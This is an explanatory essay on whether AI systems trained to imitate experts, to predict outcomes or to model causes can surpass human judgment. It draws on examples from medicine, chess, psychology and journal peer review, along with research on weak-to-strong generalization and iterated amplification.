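# Imitating Expert Judgments or Modelling the Underlying System: Two Routes to Superhuman Judgment

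## Copying experts, predicting outcomes and modelling causes

Doctors, weather forecasters and economists all make judgments about systems too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Developers can train an AI system to copy these experts by giving it past cases with the expert's verdict on each. They can instead train it on the body, the atmosphere or the economy itself, using records of what happened or knowledge of how these systems work. Either kind of AI system might come to judge better than people do. Which is more likely to do so, and which one's advice people should act on, depends first on what exactly each has learned.

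### Three things a model can learn

Take one case, say a patient whose age, blood pressure and test results are on file. A model can learn three different probabilities about that patient (the vertical bar reads "given"):

- P(expert's answer | case): the chance that an expert who saw this case would give a certain answer, such as "operate".
- P(outcome | case): the chance of a certain result, such as survival, when the patient gets whatever care such patients usually get.
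- P(outcome | do(action), case): the chance of that result if someone took a particular action, whatever the usual care would have been.

Training on an expert's answers is called imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, by observing one or more proficient agents. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the model learns to predict which action the expert chose in each situation. A variant called inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goal behind the expert's choices and then searches for actions that serve it. Large language models begin with imitation on a vast scale, learning to predict the next words of text that people wrote.

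Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, formalises imitation in medicine as minimising the difference between the model's distribution of treatment choices and the clinicians' distribution. This objective doesn't include patient outcomes, so developers can train the model without waiting ten years to see who had a heart attack. But if a medical community treats a disease badly, a model that copies it faithfully will treat the disease just as badly.

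Outcome prediction uses the same inputs as copying experts, but the target is what happened instead of what the expert judged. Psychologists were comparing the two long before neural networks could do either. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* describes their lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik and uses two linear equations over the same cues, one for the true state of affairs and one for a person's judgment of it. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, made this comparison by asking 97 student and experienced nurses whether the patients in 25 scenarios, all based on real records, were at risk of acute deterioration. On paper cases the nurses gave body temperature a typical weight of 0.149, where the records supported 0.052, and level of consciousness 0.245, where the records supported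 0.301. A network trained on the nurses' answers would also give temperature too much weight, which training on the records would avoid. But the records also reflect some clinical judgment, because Yang and Thompson counted patients as at risk if they entered intensive care, received resuscitation or died, and entry to intensive care is partly a clinician's decision.

The "do" in the last of the three expressions marks an intervention, which means that someone sets the action from outside instead of letting it arise in the usual way. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition. A structural causal model has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and from factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those outside factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant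 and leaving every other function unchanged. In hospital records, the patient's condition helps determine the treatment. Under do(treatment = surgery), the condition no longer affects which treatment the patient gets, but the treatment still affects what follows in the same way.

People often read P(outcome | case) as though it predicted the effect of an intervention. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from medicine. A model built on data from more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand estimates one woman's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk, so the difference is not a reason for her to stop taking it. Another model accurately predicted that pneumonia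 patients with asthma were unlikely to die, but their risk was low because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home because of this prediction would have deprived them of that care. Weisenthal finds the same problem in the calculator behind American statin guidelines, which estimates a patient's risk but not the risk under treatment.

Sometimes an adviser only needs to predict outcomes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs P(rain | today's weather), because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The "do" matters when acting on the advice changes the predicted outcome, which is the purpose of treatments and economic policies.

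After a cardiac arrest, an expert's prediction, the recorded outcome and the outcome under continued treatment can all differ for the same patient. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody will ever know whether continued treatment would have brought recovery, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Their records show no recovery. The families wanted to know whether continued treatment would have brought recovery, but the only available answers are guesses from three to five experts per patient, which the paper treats as evidence of expert belief and not as the truth. If a developer labels all these patients as failures to recover, the model largely learns to imitate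 doctors' past decisions to limit or stop treatment, even though the developer thinks it was trained on outcomes.

### What a model learns from, and what form it takes

Developers also choose whether the model is a function fitted to data, with no readable account of why it gives its answers, or an explicit set of rules or equations. This choice is separate from the choice of target, and all four combinations exist.

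| | Fitted function | Explicit rules or mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Target: experts' answers** | A neural network copying doctors' choices | An expert system encoding doctors' rules |
| **Target: the system's behaviour** | A neural network predicting the weather | A physics simulation of the atmosphere |

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics, is the classic expert system. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology* puts its knowledge base at about 500 rules. Its builders took the rules from clinicians and added an engine that applied them to facts about the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health* reports that it chose antibiotics at least as well as human experts. Anyone could read its rules, but they described how doctors reason about an infection, not how an infection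 develops. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet* contrasts traditional weather models, built from equations for the physics of the atmosphere, with learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which do not use those equations. GraphCast is as opaque as a network that copies doctors, but it predicts the behaviour of the atmosphere rather than a forecaster's opinion.

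So knowing whether a model is readable or a black box isn't enough to tell whether it copies experts. Economists debate a related choice of form, between "structural" and "reduced-form" models.

Predicting the effects of an intervention does not always require an explicit causal model. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the treatment, so the data already show what happens when someone intervenes, and van Geloven and colleagues point out that purely predictive methods then suffice. But trials tend to be small and to admit a narrow range of patients, and developers who work from ordinary patient records also need causal assumptions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) combines a predictive baseline with a separate model of the effects of preventive treatment, and applies its methods to records of 4 million people in Britain. Game-playing programs can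 intervene far more easily. A chess program that plays against itself chooses its own moves, and the rules determine who won, which is why Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, does not count self-play as imitation.

A world model predicts how a system's state changes, including in response to actions. It estimates P(next state | current state, action), and applying this estimate repeatedly predicts the effects of a plan several steps ahead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. Its own definition covers only the physical world and describes a compressed model of that world's state transitions, built with finite computing power. The paper also describes a split between researchers who want a world model mainly for understanding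 the present situation and those who judge it by its forecasts. The split matters in practice because a video generator can produce lifelike futures and still be useless for steering a robot if it gets the effects of the robot's actions wrong. A world model that gets those effects right is to that extent a causal model, whether it consists of equations or a network's weights.

### An invented example: 1,000 patients

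In this invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients with one disease, 500 of them severely ill and 500 mildly ill. A treatment helps both groups, but the doctors disagree about when to use it. Suppose severity is the only thing that affects both a doctor's choice and a patient's chances.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
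| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

For a severe patient, P(expert's answer | case) is the 80% chance that the doctor treats. P(outcome | case) is the 56% chance of survival, since 280 of the 500 severe patients live. P(outcome | do(action), case) is a 60% chance of survival with treatment and 40% without. For a mild patient, the chance that the doctor treats is 20%, and the chance of survival is 91% overall, 95% with treatment and 90% without.

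Under the doctors, 735 patients survive, or 73.5%. A copy that reproduced their habits exactly, treating a random 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, would do equally well. A copy that always follows the majority choice treats every severe patient and no mild one, so 300 + 450 = 750 survive, or 75%. It beats the doctors because it drops their inconsistency. Treating everyone would save 300 + 475 = 775, or 77.5%, but the copy cannot reveal this because it follows the doctors' majority choice, and they leave four in five mild patients untreated. This is a shared bias, an error most experts make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. A model of outcomes under each action exposes the error by showing that 95% of mild patients survive with treatment and 90% without it.

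Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, tested the majority rule on real patient records. They fitted decision trees, which a clinician can read, to doctors' choices and then estimated what would happen if every patient got the most common treatment for patients like them. For 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, the rule scored 0.7 against the clinicians' −1.1, on a scale where higher is better and one unit is a point on an index of disease activity. For 11,482 patients with sepsis, it scored 74.1 against 71.6, or about 87% survival against 86%. The arthritis result is fairly convincing, but the sepsis estimate varied so much between splits of the data that the clinicians' score lies well inside its range. Both results also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

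The invented hospital shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose the severity column is deleted, so the training data no longer include how ill each patient was, although the doctors could see it. Treated patients now appear to do worse than untreated ones, with 67% surviving against 80%. A model that predicts survival from treatment alone reproduces those figures perfectly, but a hospital that based its decisions on them would treat nobody and save only 650 patients. A model that copies the doctors learns that they treat 50% of patients, but not which ones. If it decided by coin toss, about 712 patients would survive, fewer than under the doctors. More records without severity would not improve either model.

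The answer to the causal question has not changed. Averaged over the true mix of patients, survival is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5% if everyone gets the treatment and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% if no one does. To find these rates, an analyst needs the severity column back or a trial that assigns treatment at random.

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a real case of the reversal, from a comparison of open surgery with a keyhole method for kidney stones in 700 patients. Open surgery succeeded more often with small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and with large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). But its overall success rate was lower (78.0% against 82.6%) because surgeons had used it for most of the large stones.

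In many settings, imitators lack data on something the expert used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a car that learns to drive from drone footage. The human drivers watched the tail light of the car in front, which the drone could not see. In a small numerical version, the driver always earns the full reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5, no better than chance. In an example from *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), the data omit the speed limit, and the copy tends towards the experts' average speed. Zhang and colleagues also prove that behavioural cloning recovers the expert's performance when the learner sees everything the expert acted on and no hidden factor drives both action and result. How often these conditions hold is an empirical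 question. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) lists imperfect data logging and the expert's own background knowledge among the reasons they may not.

The causal estimate depends on the doctors' disagreement, which a model that copies the majority discards as noise. Some severe patients went untreated, so the records show how such patients fare without treatment. In Park and Lee's own clinic example, the physicians never disagree. They give every senior patient one treatment and every younger patient the other. None of the seniors recover, so their treatment looks worthless, yet it would produce more recoveries than the alternative if everybody got it. Adding age to the records would not show which treatment is better, since no younger patient received the seniors' treatment. That would require an experiment or knowledge of how the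 treatments work.

### Four senses of "superhuman"

Whether the 75% copy counts as superhuman depends on the comparison. Cunningham distinguishes four comparisons, each of which requires the computer's average squared error over a set of questions to be no larger than a human benchmark. Squared error is the square of the distance between an answer and the correct one.

| Sense | Benchmark for the computer's error |
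|---|---|
| Weak | The average expert's error: take each expert's error, then average |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer: average the answers, then take the error |
| Strong | The error of the best single expert |
| Super-strong | The error of the best expert on each question, picked afresh every time |

The averaged answer never does worse than the average expert, because errors in opposite directions cancel. No similar rule determines whether the medium or the strong sense is harder to satisfy. If three forecasters make independent errors, each with a mean squared error of 1, their averaged forecast has an error of about 0.33 and beats all of them. If one of the three is much better, with an error of 0.1, the averaged forecast has an error of about 0.23 and that forecaster beats it. The super-strong sense is usually the hardest to satisfy, but not always, because when two experts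 miss by the same amount in opposite directions, their average beats both.

In the invented hospital, the copy passes the weak test, but it only equals the majority verdict, which is the closest equivalent to an average when the choice is yes or no. It would fail against a single doctor who treated every patient.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong senses by cancelling noise and combining specialists, but that the super-strong sense needs something more from among the five mechanisms he proposes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator is generally not meant to outperform its expert. This is compatible with Cunningham's view because they are describing the purpose of imitation rather than its limits. Testing for any of the four senses requires correct answers that don't come from the experts. Many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth,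 so a system that had overtaken the labellers would lose marks where it correctly disagreed with them.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of imitation hold that experts' answers contain most of what people know about a field, including much that experts cannot put into words, and that a good enough copy will surpass them. Supporters of outcome prediction prefer to learn from what happened, and see no need to explain why it happened as long as the forecasts are accurate. Supporters of explicit causal models answer that advice concerns actions, often ones nobody has tried, and that predicting their effects requires a model of the mechanism. The three groups disagree on four questions. The first is whether a copy can surpass its experts, and in which of Cunningham's senses. The second is whether advice on new actions requires causal structure or only enough varied data. The third is whether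 a capable imitator or predictor already contains a causal model, acquired because it helps with prediction. The fourth is which kind of advice people can check before acting on it, the kind that resembles what an expert would say or the kind that comes with a stated mechanism.

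## How a system trained to copy experts can outperform them

Suppose a radiologist measures tumours on scans. Her measurements are 2 millimetres too high on average, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres because her attention varies from day to day. The constant part of her error is bias and the scatter is noise. As long as the noise averages out to zero, her expected squared error is

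bias² + variance of the noise = 2² + 4² = 20.

A model trained on enough of her measurements can learn the average answer she gives for each kind of scan and give that answer every time. This removes the noise and leaves a squared error of 2² = 4. The model is then far more accurate than she is, although it was never given a tumour's true size. Training on more of her measurements cannot reduce this error, because the average it copies is 2 millimetres too high.

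If several radiologists supply the data, the model reproduces only the bias they share. If one tends to measure 2 millimetres too high and another 2 millimetres too low, a model that learns their average makes neither mistake. So how far a copy can outperform its experts depends on how much of their error is shared. If the radiologist's bias had been 4 and her noise 2, her squared error would still have been 20, but the copy's would have been 16.

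### Models of the judge

Psychologists found this effect with simple regressions more than fifty years ago. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from 11 questionnaire scores, without using the diagnoses. He then checked whether the regression's predictions matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did.

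| Correlation with the diagnosis | Psychologist | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| All 29 averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The regressions generally did better than the people they copied, and this held when Goldberg fitted them on a small set of cases and compared them on new ones. But there was no gain over the averaged judgment of all 29. His formula for the regression's advantage shows why:

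advantage = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, Rs is how well the regression predicts the psychologist's ratings, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures how often the psychologist was right to depart from a linear rule. The part before the minus sign is what the regression gains by being consistent, and the part after it is the insight that a linear rule leaves out. For the typical psychologist, the gain was 0.072 and the loss 0.046. For the group, the gain was only 0.036, because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the noise, and the loss was 0.052. A more flexible model that also learns the nonlinear part of the group's judgment could avoid some of that loss.

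These improvements are small. A formula built from the actual diagnoses reached 0.44, and Goldberg proposed modelling the judge only when outcome data are unavailable.

Psychologists call the technique bootstrapping, and several meta-analyses have since supported it. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Kaufmann (2016) measured how much more accurate each of 1,110 models from 35 studies was than the judge. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates of how much results vary between studies.

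Researchers also dispute why the models win. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also beat real judges, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, weighting test scores, grades and an index of selectivity equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. If Dawes is right, the useful part of an expert's judgment in these tasks is knowing which cues matter and in which direction, and a model of the judge does well because it applies that knowledge consistently. Its success would then be weak evidence that it has learned anything subtle.

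### From averages to majority votes

Cunningham thinks an imitator can outperform people through five mechanisms: noise removal, specialization, interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge. With numerical estimates, a model removes noise by answering with the average. But a language model or a chess program has to choose among words or moves, which can't be averaged, so whether the noise disappears depends on how the model chooses.

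Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a model can win. By their definition, a model transcends its experts when its average reward on the test cases is higher than that of every single expert who produced its training data. This is Cunningham's strong sense of "superhuman", with a reward in place of squared error. In their setting, a randomly chosen expert labels each case, and the model has unlimited data and fits the labels perfectly. The probability it gives to an answer y in case x is therefore the average over the k experts:

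P(model answers y | x) = (1/k) × [P(expert 1 answers y | x) + … + P(expert k answers y | x)]

If the model picks answers in proportion to these probabilities, its average reward equals the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. This result, the paper's Proposition 1, formalizes the common intuition that a copy is never better than the original.

A model can outperform the experts it copies through a setting called temperature, which controls how it picks from its own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a language model normally picks an answer it assigns 30% probability about 30% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most probable answer. Since each expert contributed equally to the probabilities, the most probable answer is the one with the most support among them, and picking it amounts to a majority vote. Zhang,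 Zhu and colleagues prove that low temperatures let the model outperform its best expert exactly when this vote does.

In an invented example, five experts each know one field perfectly and guess among ten possible answers in the other four. On a test spread evenly over the five fields, each expert scores 28%, from 100% in one field and 10% in the rest. A model that copies the five perfectly assigns a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28% to the correct answer on any question and 8% to each of the nine wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model also scores 28%, as Proposition 1 requires. At a temperature near zero, it scores 100%, because the one expert who knows the answer always makes it the most probable.

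Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory with chess. They trained three networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only the written moves and results. The training games came from players rated up to 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. They measured each network's strength over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

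Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the 1000-rated network, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways, so a vote among them avoids most blunders.

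To explain why one network failed to improve, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players' remaining errors would then come from gaps in their understanding, which voting cannot fix. In support, they found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose. The explanation is plausible but still needs a proper test, because there were only three networks and variety was measured mostly in openings and endgames. The 1500 rating is also modest, since Stockfish rated about 1550 on the easiest setting they used. They say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

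### Specialists who write about what they know

Voting fails when the people who don't know an answer agree on a wrong one. If the four outsiders to each field in the five-expert example shared a misconception instead of guessing, each expert would score 20%. The copy would give the misconception a probability of 80%, so at low temperature, which produced a perfect score before, it would get every question wrong.

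Specialization can solve this problem. People tend to write about subjects they understand, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question about insects is mostly predicting what entomologists would say. Cunningham gives the example of a model trained on children's scans labelled by a paediatric radiologist and animals' scans labelled by a veterinary radiologist, which could outperform either radiologist across the whole set. In the earlier invented example, the model trained to copy the experts gets everything right again once each expert supplies more than half of the answers in their own field.

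The same mechanism makes a system do worse than experts on subjects where the people who write most know least. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about people born under Virgo, for example, it listed their supposed traits as facts. His model also predicts that if two specialists answered every possible question, inside and outside their fields, a computer trained on their answers would do worse than each specialist on that specialist's own subject.

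Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using a network of facts about fictional people and places that no model could have seen before. They gave simulated experts partly wrong versions of the network and trained language models on paragraphs generated from those versions. When the experts' errors were independent, training on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts produced a model with more than 80% accuracy at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

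Abreu and colleagues then divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a speciality. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy dropped as the experts wrote more about other topics. The researchers also prove that a model copying two experts can beat both only if, on average, the better expert on a question is also the one more likely to answer it.

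This depends on who handled the difficult cases in the training data, which developers can sometimes check. If a hospital's records show that difficult cases go to the most experienced doctors, a system trained on those records learns mainly from those doctors. If difficult cases go to whoever is on duty, it learns the common practice of the whole staff.

### Answers that no single expert has

In the mechanisms described so far, somebody in the data already knew each answer. Cunningham's other mechanisms could produce a better answer than any expert would give to the same question.

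Interpolation combines what different people know. Suppose three unknown effects, a, b and c, can each raise or lower some quantity. One researcher observes that a + b + c = 8 and a − b + c = 4, so learns that b = 2. Another observes that a + b + c = 8 and a + b − c = 6, so learns that c = 1. Neither has enough information to work out a − b − c. A model trained on both sets of observations can use ordinary inference to find that a = 5 and therefore a − b − c = 2.

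Abreu and colleagues built an experimental version. Some questions required combining two facts known by different experts, such as who a person's employer is and where that employer was born. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that individual experts did know, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could. Simple guessing strategies scored 20%. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. Letting it write out the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60%. In that case the model only has to recall one expert's fact and then another's, which is a form of specialization.

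Models can combine expertise from different contributors, but in this experiment that was much less reliable than voting or specialization. The model was also tiny by 2026 standards, and the facts involved were simple. The result shows that imitation can produce answers beyond the ability of any individual contributor, but it does not establish the extent to which today's largest models do this.

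A model trained to copy experts might also outperform them by having better priors, which here means built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when filling gaps in the data. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. He suggests asking it about Venus in two ways. The question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" prompts the model to answer as an astronomer would. The unfinished record "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" prompts it to predict the observation itself, which may follow the unnoticed cycle.

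The question prompt draws on training text that contains experts' answers, while the unfinished record draws on text that contains outcomes. In both cases the model learns by imitating what people wrote, but people write down measurements as well as opinions. Any success with the second prompt would therefore be evidence for learning from outcomes. As of 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people in this way.

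Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to state it. Many people can recognise a persuasive paragraph but cannot write one. A model that learns their reactions well enough can search through thousands of paragraphs for the one they would find most persuasive. Cunningham cites a summarization system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. The system went beyond imitation by optimising its output against a learned copy of human judgment, but all its information about quality came from people. This approach works only where people judge better than they perform. It would not have helped the doctors in the invented hospital, who undervalued treatment for mild cases and would presumably have given a low rating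 to a plan that treated them.

### Strong students of weak teachers

In all these cases, the model learns only from its experts' answers. A large language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text before it sees those answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such a model can learn from a worse teacher without picking up all the teacher's mistakes.

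They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples, errors included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher).

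If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level model as its teacher, and nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded it for confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

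The teacher's limited ability led it to make mistakes on particular kinds of question rather than at random, and a student that perfectly learned the teacher's habits would have repeated them. Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to what the student already knew. In their account, the labels only had to indicate which of GPT-4's existing abilities the task called for, rather than teach it the task. Drawing on the student's existing knowledge is therefore the only mechanism in this section that can remove a bias shared by everyone who supplied the labels.

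But the student must get its extra knowledge from somewhere, and Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had already been trained on text by people who could do the tasks well. If a future model's superhuman knowledge never appears in human text, training on ordinary labels may not bring it out as easily. They also note that a small model's errors may be unnatural for GPT-4 to copy, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of how people think. Such a model could easily learn to answer as its human teachers would, mistakes included, a failure that alignment researchers call the human simulator.

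*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the teacher's loss is 10 and the disagreement measures 3, the student's loss is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher perfectly never disagrees with it, so the result guarantees no gain. Consistent with this, the paper warns against training the student for too long on the weaker teacher's labels, though it also finds that a good teacher remains necessary. Two papers from May 2026 look for the source of the gain in the student. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses the gain as drawing out features from knowledge the student already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines the contribution of pre-training.

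Fine-tuning a medical adviser on doctors' decisions might therefore produce something better than the doctors, if the underlying model has also read the clinical trials that contradict their decisions. It might equally produce a model that copies the doctors faithfully. Burns and colleagues could tell these outcomes apart in their own experiments only because they had the correct answers.

### Training on journals' decisions

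The largest recent gain over human experts comes from a field where few questions have a correct answer. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to judge research ideas using records of which journals had published which articles. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, then trained the models to predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to.

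A study in management research compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members and with 174 junior researchers, using 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025.

| Evaluator | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 frontier models (March 2026) | 31.1% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
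| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journals' decisions | 59.2% |

The votes exclude ties. The winning model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and learned from 4,479 examples. Across the study's eight fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. When Gong and colleagues kept only the models' most confident 10% of predictions, average accuracy rose to 94.6%.

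Noise in individual judgments explains only part of the gap. The junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, enough to cancel a good deal of noise. Voting raised their score by 9 percentage points but still left them 18 points behind the model. The model had apparently learned patterns from thousands of past decisions that the raters either didn't know or couldn't apply to a short pitch. Gong and colleagues interpret these patterns as tacit standards that members of a profession follow but can't fully state.

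The model, however, learned to predict where articles appeared. Experts made those publication decisions, so the model beat editors at anticipating their own profession's verdicts. The test did not measure whether it would also beat them at recognising research that turns out to be true or useful. Gong and colleagues call the journal's tier a proxy for quality and warn that the models may inherit a known preference for incremental work over novel work. If journals undervalue a certain kind of idea, a model that undervalues it in the same way is scored as correct. The result is strong evidence that a model trained to copy experts can represent their profession's judgment better than most of its members do, but not that it corrects errors the profession shares.

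### Imitating short steps and combining them

People can also use an imitator many times to answer one question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might split this into the country's population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. If a model has learned to split questions and combine answers in the same way, many copies of it can work at once, each faster than a person.

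Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that no single person can perform or judge well, such as designing a transit system. A person breaks a question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer without breaking the question down. In the next round the person has a better model to help, so the combined answers improve, and the model is trained on those. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the imitative version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

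In one of Christiano and colleagues' test tasks, a model must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. Suppose the model can follow one shuffle. A person can then answer a question about two shuffles by consulting it twice. Once the model has learned to answer those questions directly, consulting it twice covers four shuffles, and six doublings cover 64. Nobody has to demonstrate all 64. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero improve through a similar loop, but the rules of the game determine who won. In the shuffling task, the only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers.

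The method worked on all five test tasks. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program, not a person, split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

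Errors could also build up. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each independently correct 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, about 37% of final answers will be correct. A person can improve on that by checking the parts against each other. But if the person always splits a type of question in the wrong way, accuracy will be lower, and every copy of the model will learn the same wrong split.

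Amplification can therefore let an imitator outperform its experts on problems they could solve with enough time and assistants, but it doesn't supply missing facts. If nobody has recorded how many pineapples Danes eat, no number of assistants will work it out by dividing the question further.

### The ceiling objection and shared bias

Leike and colleagues, who described the approach with the pineapples as one alternative to their own, were sceptical of imitation in general. They argued that even a perfect imitator only performs as well as its source, and that superhuman results from imitation typically come from acting faster and more consistently. They added that the crucial step in solving a problem, such as noticing an analogy with another field, may be barely visible in an expert's behaviour. They concluded that imitation was unlikely to compete with other training methods in the long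 run, though it might produce useful research assistants.

A model that copies a single expert is largely limited by what that expert knows. Goldberg's regressions improved on the experts by being more consistent, and the radiologist's copy stops improving at a squared error of 4. A model that copies a group can match the knowledge of the whole group, which may be far greater than any one member's. Proposition 1 confirms that a model cannot beat the group's best member if it reproduces the group's mixture of answers. But the two chess networks trained on weaker players beat everyone they learned from, and the model trained on simulated experts learned far more than any of those experts knew.

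Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a related point about language models. They argue that imitation is limited by what the demonstrations contain, but that demonstrations don't have to be a person's unaided work. They can come from a search program, a model using tools, or many attempts filtered by a checker. Iterated amplification also produces better demonstrations than the expert's own. Li and Liu accept, however, that imitation gives the model no signal for discovering a behaviour if no demonstration contains any evidence of it. Their disagreement with Leike and colleagues is then partly about what to call imitation, because when a checker selects examples that pass a test, some of the information comes from the test rather than the expert.

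Shared bias is harder to overcome, and voting can make it worse. In the invented hospital, the doctors wrongly left most mild patients untreated, and the copy that followed the majority left all of them untreated. Training on more doctors with the same habits would only make the copy more confident. Specialization would help if some doctors understood mild cases better and saw more of them, and a model also trained on reports of trials of the treatment might depart from the majority.

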